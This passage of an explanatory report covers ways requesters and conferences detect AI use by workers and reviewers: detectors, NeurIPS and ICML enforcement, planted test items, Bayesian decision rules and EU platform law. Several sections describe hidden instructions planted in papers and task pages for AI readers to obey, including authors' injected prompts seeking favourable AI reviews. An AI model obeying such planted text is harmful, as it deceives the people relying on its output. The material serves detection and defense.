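Detectors that estimate how much AI editing a text has had try to solve this problem, but AI editing is harder to recognize than AI generation. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) compared 14 measures of style and found no consistent pattern in AI-edited text. Individual words were more revealing. "Notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often.

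Detectors tested mainly on English may not work in other languages. Pangram caught only 71% of AI text in languages other than English, and an open detector caught 36%. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), the commercial detector Originality.AI wrongly flagged 8% of human-written Arabic articles, and 88% of those that two AI models had lightly polished. Translation is a further problem. If a worker drafts in Arabic and has an AI translate the draft into English, the judgment is the worker's, but the AI chose every English word. Tests on unaided English writing don't measure that worker's risk of being flagged.

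Short answers give a detector less evidence. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the essayist Freddie deBoer (2026) reports that Pangram labeled a passage of about 300 words entirely AI-written, with high confidence, but labeled the 5,000-word essay containing it entirely human. Pangram also labeled parts of the passage human when they were tested alone. One writer's experience can't establish an error rate, but it shows that a confident verdict can depend on where someone cuts the text. This is a serious weakness when the text is a worker's 80-word critique.

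Two good detectors can also disagree. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that an earlier version of Pangram had labeled AI-written and 500 it had labeled human. GPTZero disagreed with Pangram on 118 of the 1,000 articles, and it labeled 108 of those human where Pangram had labeled them AI-written. Requiring both detectors to agree would reduce false accusations, but it would also miss many AI-written texts.

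As with checks for browser agents, a requester should test a detector on the kind of work it requests, in the usual length and languages. The test should include human answers that an AI has polished or translated. Without them, the requester can't know how to interpret a flag on a worker whose contract permits such help.

### From score to rejection at NeurIPS

In 2026 the NeurIPS machine-learning conference used detector scores to reject papers, but only in its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The case concerned authors, not reviewers. The rules required people to substantially write the papers and allowed AI only for copyediting or similar minor changes. NeurIPS (2026) reports in a blog post that 273 of 969 submissions (28%) received a score of 100% from the Pangram detector.

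That score is the percentage of a paper's windows that Pangram flags. Each window is about 250 to 350 words long, and Pangram flags it if it gives more than a 75% probability that the window contains AI-generated text. A paper could therefore score 100% even if every window contained some human writing.

To check the detector, the organizers ran it on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on the social effects of computing that took place before ChatGPT was released. None scored 50% or higher. They then tried smaller windows, to reduce the chance that a little AI text would cause a long human passage to be flagged. On ten position papers that ChatGPT had written, the average score fell from 100% with the usual windows to 91% with 100-word windows and 62% with 50-word windows. They chose 100-word windows, and the share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 43% to 13%.

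Finally, they took ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 proofread, rewrite, translate or replace them. Pangram flagged the clearly impermissible uses and none of those the organizers considered permissible. This is encouraging, but ten passages are too few to rule out even a fairly high error rate. The result also fits poorly with that of Karr and colleagues, who found that Pangram flagged 64% of rewritten abstracts, though they used different texts, a different AI model and a different prompt.

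The organizers rejected 178 papers without the usual right of appeal:

| Score | Additional grounds | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper or several solo-authored submissions, at least one of them above the cutoff | 79 |
| At least 50% | The author had declared no AI use, or had declared nothing | 22 |

Another 123 papers scored between 80% and 90% without additional grounds. Their authors had until June 15 to show that they had followed the rules. They had to supply versions of the paper from before and after AI editing, with its version history, and explain how they had checked the AI's changes.

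The controls make it unlikely that many of the rejected papers were written without AI. Papers are harder to judge when people developed the argument and an AI heavily reworded it. NeurIPS recognized this problem and argued that authors, rather than the research community, should bear the burden of telling careful AI use from careless use. That is a defensible choice for a conference with few reviewers, but it means a rejection doesn't establish who developed the argument.

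The 50% cutoff is the hardest to defend because it treats a denial of AI use as grounds for suspicion. At the same score, a paper would have stayed under consideration if its author had admitted using AI, so an author with a misleading score was worse off for truthfully denying it.

Some researchers objected to the whole procedure. According to an AI-written summary on the news site PulseAugur, one Reddit user called the detector uncalibrated and ran it on papers by the track's chairs, getting scores from 24% to 69%. All the scores were below the 80% cutoff, and the user did not claim that an AI had written the papers. We can't tell whether the scores were errors without knowing how the chairs wrote the papers or which windows the user chose. NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many of the 123 authors supplied evidence or how many kept their place.

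Applying the same procedure to reviewers would be riskier. A long paper contains dozens of windows, so a few errors barely change its score. A 300-word review may fill only one window of the usual size, and its score would then be either 0% or 100%.

ICLR was more cautious with its 2026 reviews and papers. It used detectors to decide which ones to examine, and acted only after the senior researchers overseeing the reviews found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference or a false claim. This protects careful people whose writing resembles an AI's, but it also lets through AI-written reviews that contain no obvious mistakes.

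### Recognizing AI writing by eye

Most requesters who notice AI use still rely on their own reading. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use mentioned an AI-like style, 19 mentioned overly fluent or generic answers, and only five had used a detector. Emi recommends looking for bold headings followed by a colon, shallow requests for more experiments, and long passages with little content.

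Readers vary in how well they detect AI text. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each. Their average AUC was 0.70, better than chance but far from perfect. One officer lowered the average by giving nearly every essay the same rating. The researchers also scored the officers against GPTZero's verdicts rather than known authorship. Experience probably helps, since *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detected AI text accurately. A requester could test its reviewers on answers of known origin and rely only on those who do well.

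Suspicion can also affect judgments of quality. The admissions officers gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for an automated measure of quality and for GPTZero's classification. Different people should judge authorship and quality, because if one person does both, a mistaken suspicion may lower the worker's rating twice.

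Comparing answers from different workers can reveal signs of AI use that a single answer doesn't. Fourteen of the 44 researchers had noticed high similarity between different workers' answers. Liang and colleagues found that the conference reviews most similar to others of the same paper had a higher estimated share of AI text.

Honest workers who critique the same reply may use the same phrases, because they will often describe the same fault and may borrow words from the same instructions. Chance matches also become common when someone checks many phrases. Suppose each of 1,000 phrases has a 2% chance of appearing in an honest critique, and five people critique each item. A given phrase will appear in three or more of the five critiques only about once in 13,000 items, but someone who checks all 1,000 phrases on 100 items should expect about eight such matches among honest workers.

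Shared mistakes are stronger evidence, as they are when detecting cheating in exams. If three workers criticize a reply for an error it doesn't contain, or cite the same nonexistent study, the requester can ask several AI models to critique that reply and check whether any makes the same mistake. A match would suggest that the criticism came from an AI model. Whether or not the workers used AI, they would have submitted a false criticism.

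## Planting hidden instructions and test questions

A requester can hide an instruction in the task that people won't see but an AI will read, asking the AI to include a certain phrase in its answer. If a worker's answer contains the phrase, an AI probably read the task and wrote at least part of the answer. Unlike judging a text by its style, this method doesn't depend on the requester's approximate knowledge of how honest people write.

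The phrase that a hidden instruction asks for should be random. If a conference draws each paper's opening at random from a list of 1,200, a reviewer who hasn't seen the instruction has at most a 1 in 1,200 chance of matching it. This is true even for someone who naturally writes like an AI, because the limit depends only on the draw. There is no such known limit if every paper asks for the same opening, such as "This paper addresses an important problem", because some people already begin reviews that way and nobody knows exactly how many.

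### Choosing a phrase that honest people won't match

Rao and colleagues tested three kinds of phrase. The first was an opening assembled from stock parts, as in the example. The second was a technical term drawn from 1,000 rare keywords. The third was an invented citation pairing one of 9,999 common US surnames with a year from 2014 to 2024. They hid the instruction in white text at the end of conference papers and asked four models, all now old, to review them: ChatGPT 4o, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

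They also mixed 100 AI-written reviews containing the planted phrases with 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021, which predate ChatGPT. They measured how many of the 100 they could catch while keeping the family-wise error rate to 1%.

| Phrase | Possibilities | AI reviews that included it | Caught at a 1% family-wise error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening words | 1,200 | 80–96%, depending on the model | 6% |
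| Technical term | 1,000 | 45–95% | 0% |
| Invented citation | 109,989 | 95–100% | 100% |

The models usually followed the instruction for all three kinds, but only the citation had enough possibilities to be useful across a whole conference. With 1,200 openings, the expected number of chance matches in 10,000 human reviews is at most about eight (10,000/1,200), and it is that high only if every review begins with one of the 1,200. Only 1.2% of the ICLR 2021 reviews did, or about 120, so the expected number was 0.1. That still leaves a risk of nearly 10% of accusing at least one innocent person, which is too high for a serious penalty.

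The test that Rao and colleagues designed extends this reasoning. The organizer counts every appearance of any listed phrase in any review, without looking at which phrase each paper received. An appearance in an honest review becomes a false flag only if the draw happened to pick that phrase for that paper. Therefore:

family-wise error rate ≤ number of appearances / number of phrases in the list

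The ICLR 2021 reviews contained about 320 citations from the list. Since 320/109,989 is about 0.3%, the organizer could flag every match and still stay below 1%. The same reviews contained an average of 4.6 of the rare technical terms each, or about 46,000 in all. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 46 expected false flags.

When the ratio is too high, the test sets aside both reviews that contain many listed phrases and phrases that appear in many reviews, until the ratio is low enough. This happens before the organizer looks at the draw, so it can't favor or harm any particular person. But it also sets aside AI-written reviews, which is why the test caught so few of the ones with planted openings or technical terms.

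With a Bonferroni correction, the organizer could never flag anyone. Keeping the family-wise error rate at 5% across 10,000 reviews would require each review's risk of a false flag to be below 5 in a million, but even with the citations, the chance of drawing a particular one is about 9 in a million. The new test avoids this by taking into account that most honest reviews contain no listed phrase and so can't be falsely flagged.

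### ICML's 795 reviews

In 2026, ICML used this method to enforce the stricter of its two AI policies, a total ban. The more permissive policy allowed some help, such as polishing the review. The organizers offered both because past reviewers were split in a small survey. Agarwal and colleagues report that about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy.

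Authors could insist on the ban for their own paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to work under it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors insisted on it for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the ban, 34% preferred the permissive policy, and half would accept either. In the main track, apart from 486 people who joined late, only those who had chosen the ban or accepted either policy had to follow it.

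The organizers built a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is below 1 in 10 billion. If each of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the ban had contained one pair from the dictionary by chance, the chance of any false match would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

The organizers' published family-wise error rate, 1 in 10,000, is higher, probably because a review can contain several dictionary phrases and the number of pairs grows quickly with each added phrase. Eight phrases form 28 pairs. If every review contained eight, the same calculation would give almost exactly 1 in 10,000.

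The search flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. Someone then read each one to check that the reviewer wasn't simply mentioning the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues report that some reviewers wrote in to admit the violation, though the post doesn't give the number. These admissions independently support the method.

The conference removed all 795 reviews. It had flagged more than half of the reviews written by 51 of these people, so it deleted the rest of their reviews too and dropped them as reviewers. Each submission had to nominate one of its authors as a "reciprocal reviewer", and 398 of the 506 were serving in that role. ICML rejected the 497 papers connected with them. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for an active submission. (The first version of the announcement wrongly tied the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organizers corrected it on March 26.)

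### How much AI use the phrases missed

The 795 reviews are 1.5% of those written under the ban, and the true share involving AI was almost certainly much higher. In an anonymous survey after the review process ended, 165 of 732 reviewers under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded people the conference had already caught, but they made up only about 4% or 5% of reviewers under the ban. About 7% of all reviewers responded, so the 22.5% may not represent everyone.

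Kim and colleagues also ran the Pangram detector on 1,000 reviews by people the conference had randomly assigned to one of the policies. Pangram classified 48% of the reviews under the ban as human-written, compared with 35% under the permissive policy. The ban seems to have reduced AI use without coming close to ending it.

Models that ignored the hidden instruction explain only a little of the gap. Shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models followed it more than 80% of the time. Correcting for this by dividing by 0.8 raises the 1.5% to only about 1.9%. The rest of the gap must come mainly from AI use that didn't put both phrases in the submitted review. For example, a reviewer might ask a chatbot to explain a proof and then write the review unaided. Two-thirds of the surveyed reviewers who used AI had used it to understand the paper.

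A match shows that an AI with access to the paper produced some of the review's text, but not how much. A reviewer could write the whole review, give it to a chatbot along with the paper for polishing, and get back a version with both phrases added. That would still violate a total ban, so ICML didn't need to know whether the reviewer or the AI had judged the paper.

Under the permissive policy, the same reviewer might have done nothing wrong. The test flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews written under this policy, and ICML took no action on them. Similarly, a requester that lets workers polish their answers with AI could treat a match as a reason to look more closely, but not as proof that the worker delegated the task.

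### The dispute at NeurIPS

Some ICML survey respondents suggested that conferences should supply an approved AI and log its use. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook took a similar approach, allowing main-track reviewers to use only an AI supplied by the conference, and only on certain papers. For this experiment, NeurIPS planned to randomly assign each paper a participant reviewed to one of three groups: no AI, AI with minimal guidance, or AI with structured guidance. NeurIPS banned AI from reviewing altogether in a separate track for evaluations and datasets.

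NeurIPS also hid instructions in papers to catch reviewers who used other chatbots, and some reviewers found them. Sören Auer, a computer scientist with eight papers to review, saw the hidden text because he sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made it visible. He assumed that the authors had planted it to manipulate AI reviewers, and rejected the first paper. He withdrew the rejection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit, he told The Transmitter (*Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, 2026).

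The mistake was reasonable because some authors do hide such instructions. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that prompts for AI reviewers have even appeared in published papers, and NeurIPS forbids authors from using them. The organizers told The Transmitter that they were replying to reviewers who noticed the text and asking them not to penalize the paper. That doesn't help if a reviewer rejects the paper without saying why. A conference could prevent this by telling all reviewers in advance that it may have altered the PDFs.

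Auer also objected on principle, writing that a healthy reviewing culture can't come from "treating your reviewers as suspects". Sara Atito, another reviewer, called hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that wouldn't solve the larger problems of peer review. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, replied that the approach was feasible and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" for it. Shah is defending his own project, but the reviewers' trust has to be weighed against that of authors whose reviewers never read their papers. The check is also easier to justify at ICML, where nearly all the reviewers it could penalize had agreed to work without AI.

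Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed and in the review copy of her own paper. One of the phrases in the prompt was "This work addresses the central challenge", which a person might easily write. If every paper had the same phrases, the chance of an innocent match would depend on how people write, and the organizers would lose the guarantee that comes from drawing phrases at random. They declined to discuss the details, and NeurIPS does not appear to have published how many reviews it flagged.

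### Hiding instructions in annotation tasks

A requester can hide the same kind of instruction in a task page. When Rilla and colleagues tested nine browser agents, a hidden instruction was the only check that caught five of them on every run. For workers who paste a task into a chatbot, the closest evidence comes from homework. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless wrote instructions into assignments using characters that fonts don't display (*On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses*, 2026). Copying the visible text usually copies these characters too.

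The hidden text asked for a fixed code at the end of the reply. Each model received four assignments three times, and the results varied widely:

| Models | Replies that included the code |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 to 4, Gemini 1.5 to 3, Grok 4 Fast, GPT-4 models, Qwen3 235B | All |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1, Mistral Codestral | Fewer than half |
| The latest GPT-5 models, Llama 3 and 4, Mistral Large and Medium, Qwen2.5 72B | None |

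The study included no real student work, so it shows which models would reveal copying but not how many students the method would catch. A requester whose workers mostly use a chatbot in the last row would catch almost nobody and might wrongly conclude that the workers were honest.

These results are already out of date. In August 2026 Aiersilan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol still didn't produce the code, while Claude Opus 5 didn't follow the instruction and told the user that the message contained hidden text. A worker who saw that warning would learn about the check. Developers have good reason to make models behave this way, because attackers use hidden instructions to take control of AI systems. As models get better at resisting these attacks, the method will stop working.

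### Using the method when the answer is a click

If workers only click on an option and write nothing, a requester can't check their answers for a planted phrase, but could use hidden text to tell the AI which option to choose. Suppose the requester adds 20 extra comparisons to a worker's batch and tosses a coin for each one to decide which of the two replies the AI is told to prefer. An honest worker can't see the hidden text, so they will choose that reply about half the time, whatever their taste or skill.

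An honest worker has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of matching at least 19 of the 20. If the requester checks 500 honest workers, the chance of falsely flagging any of them is about 1%. If a chatbot follows the instruction 90% of the time and otherwise chooses either reply equally often, a worker who copies all its answers will match at least 19 about 74% of the time.

This would solve a problem with answer-similarity indices, which require an estimate of how often an honest worker would agree with the AI. Here the coin sets that rate at 50%. But nobody appears to have published a test of this design, and it fails completely if the chatbot ignores the hidden text. The requester would also have to discard the 20 answers, having deliberately tried to corrupt them. Aiersilan and colleagues advise against hidden instructions that produce wrong answers. That is sound advice for homework, but in annotation,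 keeping the extra items out of the dataset would avoid most of the harm.

### Screen readers and disclosure

The calculations assume that honest workers don't encounter the hidden text. Blind workers may encounter it, because a screen reader can read aloud text that is invisible on the page. If they hear an instruction to include an odd phrase, they may think it is part of the task and follow it. Their answer would then contain the phrase, however unlikely it was to appear by chance.

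A requester can reduce this risk by wording the instruction so that it clearly addresses only an AI, and by giving screen-reader users a clean copy. A web page can also mark text for screen readers to skip, but some browser agents read pages through the same accessibility information and could miss the instruction too. A person who finds hidden text by accident, as Auer did, needs somewhere to ask about it.

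Aiersilan and colleagues recommend announcing at the start that checks may take place, and treating a match as a reason to talk to the person. They expect the announcement to deter more copying than the check catches, but they didn't test this. They also acknowledge that the announcement makes people more suspicious of the text they are given. ICML's experience suggests that some workers would still be caught, because it caught reviewers even though its method was public for almost the entire review period. A requester can also tell workers that it checks for AI use without explaining how.

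### Questions that AI models get wrong

A requester can plant ordinary items that people answer correctly and AI models don't, instead of hiding an instruction. To find such items, it would run its own tasks through several current models, keep the items they fail repeatedly, and confirm that trusted workers find them easy. It should then retest the models on those items, because some of the original failures will have been chance, and the models will fail those items less often the second time.

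Suppose trusted workers miss each of ten such items 5% of the time and a chatbot misses each one 90% of the time. An honest worker then has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of missing five or more, while someone who copies every answer from the chatbot will almost always miss that many. In practice, the difference in error rates is often smaller. Even on the chemistry question about particles, which most students got right, the chatbots were right about half the time.

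A worker can score low on these items without using AI. Someone who guesses between two options on each item will miss at least five of ten about 62% of the time. To distinguish careless workers from those who use AI, the requester can include items that both people and AI models find easy. A careless worker will often miss these too, but someone who copies from an AI should get them right. Even then, an honest worker who misunderstands one rule could miss every planted item that depends on it, so the planted items should test different things.

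These test questions also become less useful as models improve. If a new version of the chatbot misses each item 30% of the time instead of 90%, a worker who copies all its answers will miss five or more only about 15% of the time. Honest workers' scores won't change, so the requester can't tell from them that the check has stopped working. The requester has to rerun the items on current models after each major release, replace those the models now answer correctly, and keep the answers out of public datasets that developers might use for training.

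## Combining the evidence and deciding about a worker

Once a check has flagged a worker, the requester has to work out how likely the flag is to be right. For the check in the earlier examples, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%, these are the results for 10,000 submissions at different base rates:

| Base rate | Delegated submissions flagged | Honest submissions flagged | Chance that a flag is right |
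|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 of 10 | 100 of 9,990 | 7% |
| 1% | 80 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 45% |
| 10% | 800 of 1,000 | 90 of 9,000 | 90% |
| 30% | 2,400 of 3,000 | 70 of 7,000 | 97% |

A positive result from the same check is therefore close to conclusive for a summarizing task where 30% of workers use AI, but it is wrong more often than right in a typical Prolific study, where the rate is closer to 1%.

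Bayes' theorem gives the same results in a form that makes it easier to add more evidence:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the evidence appears in delegated work than in honest work. For a flag from this check, it is 80%/1%, or 80. At a base rate of 1%, the odds of delegation start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 80 to 99, a probability of 45%. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 20%/99%, so it cuts the odds to about a fifth of what they were.

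### Why pastes and tab switches don't multiply

If two signals are independent, a requester can multiply their likelihood ratios. Independence here means that honest workers who show one signal are no more likely than other honest workers to show the other, and that the same is true among workers who delegate.

Pasting and switching tabs are not independent signals, so multiplying their likelihood ratios overstates the evidence. Suppose 60% of delegated answers include a long paste, compared with 4% of honest ones, and workers leave the page during 80% of delegated answers and 20% of honest ones. The likelihood ratios are 15 and 4. Multiplying them gives 60, which would raise the probability that an answer was delegated from a base rate of 1% to 38%. But nearly everyone who pastes text from elsewhere has to leave the page to get it, whether from a chatbot or from their own draft. Once the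 requester knows about the paste, the tab switch adds almost nothing, so the combined ratio stays near 15 and the probability is about 13%.

Signals from different records can also share a cause. A worker with the innocent habit of drafting in Portuguese and using an AI translator will set off three checks by leaving the page, pasting, and submitting English that a text detector flags.

The best remedy is to count how often the signals occur together, both among people known to be working alone and among people known to be using a chatbot. This takes a lot of data. If 4% of honest people paste, a trial with 200 honest people will include only about eight who do, and their work is all there is to show how often other signals accompany honest pasting. A cruder option is to group the signals that a single act could produce and use only the strongest one in each group. Either way, the honest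 people in the trial should include some who translate, dictate or draft elsewhere. Otherwise, the ratios will be too high for workers who do these things.

### Adding up evidence over many tasks

Exam researchers have used this kind of updating to find candidates who saw leaked questions. *Are Exam Questions Known in Advance?* describes a method by McLeod that revises the probability of cheating after every answer. On a test with 28 questions, 15 of them leaked, the method caught 80% of cheats with a false positive rate of 3%. If only 1% of candidates had cheated, about one in five of those flagged would be cheats.

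An annotator may complete far more than 28 tasks. Suppose the requester runs the check from the table on 200 submissions from each of 500 workers. An honest worker will average two false flags and has about a 1 in 25,000 chance of getting ten or more. A cutoff of ten flags therefore has roughly a 2% risk of catching any honest worker in the whole group, so reaching it might justify action that a single flag would not. Someone who delegates 6% of their submissions to AI, about the same share as the heaviest ChatGPT users on Prolific, would reach ten flags 72% of the time.

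This assumes that every honest worker has the same 1% risk on each submission. If one worker's natural style gives them a 5% risk, they will average ten flags and reach the cutoff more than half the time. A requester can check for this by having the worker complete some tasks under supervision and seeing how often that work is flagged.

Following workers over time is worthwhile because a few of them account for most of the AI use. Sehgal and colleagues recommend that platforms vet each worker by combining quality signals from many studies, in addition to checking individual responses. A researcher who runs one survey sees each participant only once, so the platform has to do this. A platform's mistakes are also more serious, because wrongly removing a worker takes away all of their income there, while wrongly rejecting one survey costs them a dollar or two.

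### Testing a suspicion on new work

With enough checks, even honest workers will fail some. If a requester runs 20 independent checks on 500 honest workers, each with a 1% false positive rate, about 91 workers will fail at least one and about eight will fail two or more. Suppose an investigator picks one of those eight and calculates how often an honest worker would fail the same two checks. The answer is 1 in 10,000, but it is meaningless because the investigator chose the checks after seeing that the worker had failed them.

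*Tools of the data detective* (2025), a review of methods for finding fabricated data in psychology, also warns that researchers developed many of these methods for cases they already suspected, so the methods may not work as well on others. A requester should choose the check and the cutoff using other people's data, then apply them to work that did not contribute to the suspicion.

Checking new work from the same worker rules out a chance match with a chatbot, but not a match caused by a lasting trait. A worker who prefers the same replies as a chatbot will match it in both July and August, so multiplying the two months' likelihood ratios would count that shared preference twice.

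The requester also has to account for the number of workers tested, either by using a stricter cutoff, such as the Bonferroni correction, or by working with odds. *Bayesian Checks on Cheating on Tests* (van der Linden and Lewis, 2015) proposes reporting the odds that a candidate cheated instead of a p-value, which is only the chance that an honest candidate would look at least as suspicious. The odds take the base rate into account, so a low base rate raises the amount of evidence needed. Testing more workers then doesn't make any one flag less reliable, though it does increase the total number of mistakes. However, this method requires a base rate, which nobody knows for many annotation jobs.

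### How sure to be before acting

The probability needed depends on what the requester plans to do. Decision theory gives a simple rule, which is to act when:

probability of delegation > cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a miss)

If discarding an honest label is as bad as keeping an AI-generated one, the requester should discard a label once the probability that AI produced it passes 50%. If dismissing an honest worker is 99 times as bad as keeping one who delegates to AI, the requester should dismiss a worker only once the probability of delegation passes 99%. A flag with a 90% chance of being right could therefore justify dropping an answer but not dismissing the worker. Sinharay and Johnson (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to exams in *Application of Bayesian Decision Theory in Detecting Test Fraud*.

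Exam publishers make a similar distinction. According to its 2017 booklet for people taking teacher-licensing tests, ETS (the Educational Testing Service) has separate procedures for deciding whether a score is valid and for dealing with misconduct. It cancels a score if there is "substantial evidence" that the score is invalid. ETS's *Scoring Policies* define this as enough evidence to persuade a reasonable person, but less than a preponderance of the evidence ("more likely than not"). So in principle, ETS could cancel a score it thought was probably valid.

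ETS's procedure makes up for some of that. One team reviews the score, and if it finds substantial evidence against the score, it writes to the candidate, who can respond once. A panel of other staff then considers the case, and if even one member finds the evidence insufficient, the score stands. Candidates can instead accept cancellation and take a free retest or a refund. In the US, many can also ask an outside arbitrator to review the file, usually at ETS's expense. ETS tells the institutions that received a score about its doubts only if it decides to cancel the score.

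Other testing bodies offer less. GMAC's *Exam Policies* give GMAT candidates seven days to appeal, but GMAC decides the appeal itself and withholds anything that might hinder test security. AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, allows no appeal, according to its *Score Cancellation*. NCME's *Testing Standards*, published jointly with two other US professional associations, call for explaining the evidence to candidates and giving them a timely chance to answer it. New York has put some protections into law. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the law entitles a candidate to a refund or a free private retest, and leaves both sides free to go to court or arbitration.

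### Whether statistics need corroboration

Specialists disagree about whether statistics alone can support a case. Cizek and Wollack's *Handbook of Quantitative Methods for Detecting Cheating on Tests* (2017) starts from the claim that statistical evidence often requires a smaller inferential leap than more common kinds of evidence. That is fair when the alternative is a proctor's memory of a test-taker's glance. Caveon, a test-security company, takes a middle position on its blog. It argues that statistics can never prove cheating, because cheating involves intent, but that reliable statistics can show a score to be untrustworthy without an eyewitness. Caveon sells such analyses, so it benefits if people consider them sufficient.

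Its position works for discarding a label but is weaker for an accusation, because a tiny probability is only as reliable as the statistical model behind it. Suppose a calculation shows that an honest worker would match a chatbot this closely once in a million times, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that the model is badly wrong about this worker. The risk of error is then much closer to 1 in 100 than to one in a million. An admission, or a chatbot's interface text left in a pasted answer, doesn't depend on that model, so a little evidence of this kind can be worth more than further statistics from the same model.

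Human review is a weaker form of corroboration. *Bayesian Selection Policies for Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detectors* (2025) describes an automated system that flags people for review and counts a flag as a detection only when the review confirms it. This is sensible as long as the reviewer has evidence besides the flag. The people who checked flags for ICML had such evidence, because they could see whether a review included the planted phrases only to comment on the hidden text. Someone who only rereads a critique that a detector has labeled AI-written may find its style suspicious for the same reason the detector flagged it.

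### What researchers do when they suspect AI

Few requesters follow procedures like these. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers through crowdsourcing. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated answers. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so some of the less experienced researchers may have missed them.

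The researchers most often mentioned an AI-like style and fast completion. Fourteen had noticed leftover formatting marks, which the paper considers relatively clear evidence, and 13 had recognized a close resemblance to known AI output. In nine cases, workers had volunteered that they used AI. Several of these signs overlap, so a researcher who finds an answer AI-like, generic and close to what ChatGPT would write has made roughly one observation rather than three.

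The researchers could report more than one response:

| What they did | Researchers, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| Excluded the answers | 25 |
| Kept them with a label | 12 |
| Set them aside for separate analysis | 11 |
| Kept them without special treatment | 6 |
| Rejected the submission | 17 |
| Blocked the worker | 17 |
| Reported the worker to the platform | 7 |
| Withheld payment | 7 |
| Confronted the worker | 7 |
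| Took no action | 13 |

Seventeen researchers blocked a worker, more than twice as many as raised the matter with one. Judgments of style are subjective and people finish quickly for many reasons, so some of the 17 probably blocked an honest person and had no way to find out.

### Secrecy in OpenAI's contractor reviews

The contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI must judge the overall pattern without a detector. The instructions that Cox obtained also forbid them to use AI themselves, even Grammarly or a translation tool. They should not tell a worker why they suspect AI, because workers who know the signs can hide them more easily.

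Looking at the whole pattern is good advice if the clues are independent, but repetitive words and AI-style punctuation usually come from the same source. The ban on detectors is harder to defend, because the best commercial ones rarely flag unaided human writing and a requester can measure their error rates on its own tasks. Reviewers who judge by eye also make mistakes, and the instructions Cox quotes include no way to measure how often.

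The argument for secrecy has some force. A worker who learns that the requester counts pastes can start retyping, and a planted test question is useless once people recognize it. But a worker who doesn't know the reason can't offer the explanation that would clear them, such as dictation software or a translator. Mistakes like this are common enough elsewhere in platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas in which nearly a third of platform workers said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared. (Workers reported this themselves, and it concerns platform work in general rather than suspected AI use.)

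A requester can tell the worker which submissions are in question and what kind of evidence it has, such as long passages that appeared all at once, while withholding the exact cutoffs and the test questions it wants to reuse. An honest worker can then send a draft or explain a habit. A dishonest worker also learns something about the detection method, but ICML caught hundreds of reviewers with a method it had already made public.

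### What EU law requires

For some workers, this is no longer up to the requester. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organize paid work through a website or app and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It applies to any such work done in the EU, including online work, wherever the company is based. Its rules on automated management also protect self-employed people, and workers hired through an intermediary must get the same protection as those hired directly. A platform that sends annotation tasks to people in the EU could therefore fall under the directive, but unpaid peer review wouldn't.

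The directive treats a system as automated decision-making even if it only supports a decision that a person makes, so a score for suspected AI use would probably count. Platforms must then:

- tell workers, by their first working day, that the system exists, which data and main parameters it uses, and the grounds for suspending an account or refusing payment
- have a human being make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account
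- give written reasons for such a decision, or for refusing to pay, no later than the day it takes effect
- answer a request for review in writing within two weeks, and correct or compensate for a decision that infringed the worker's rights

An instruction never to tell workers the reason would be hard to reconcile with these duties, although they do not plainly require a platform to publish its exact cutoffs. Courts can order a platform to disclose even confidential evidence. The duty to give written reasons applies only to decisions that an automated system made or supported, so a company whose reviewers judged purely by eye might argue that it owed no explanation. That gap would reward the company for relying on evidence with no known error rate.

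Automated monitoring systems may not process private conversations or collect data while a person isn't working or offering to work, so a keystroke logger that captures a personal message is a legal risk as well as an intrusion. They also may not process data to infer a disability. A platform that automatically inferred from a lack of mouse movement that someone used a screen reader might break that rule, so it is safer to let workers volunteer the information.

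Member states had to put all this into national law by December 2, 2026, but only four did, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted their laws by the day before, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, since Haász's Hungarian news report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026), is filed under that country, among others. Eight countries, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. A directive binds governments, so until a country passes its own law, a worker there generally can't enforce the new rights against a private company.

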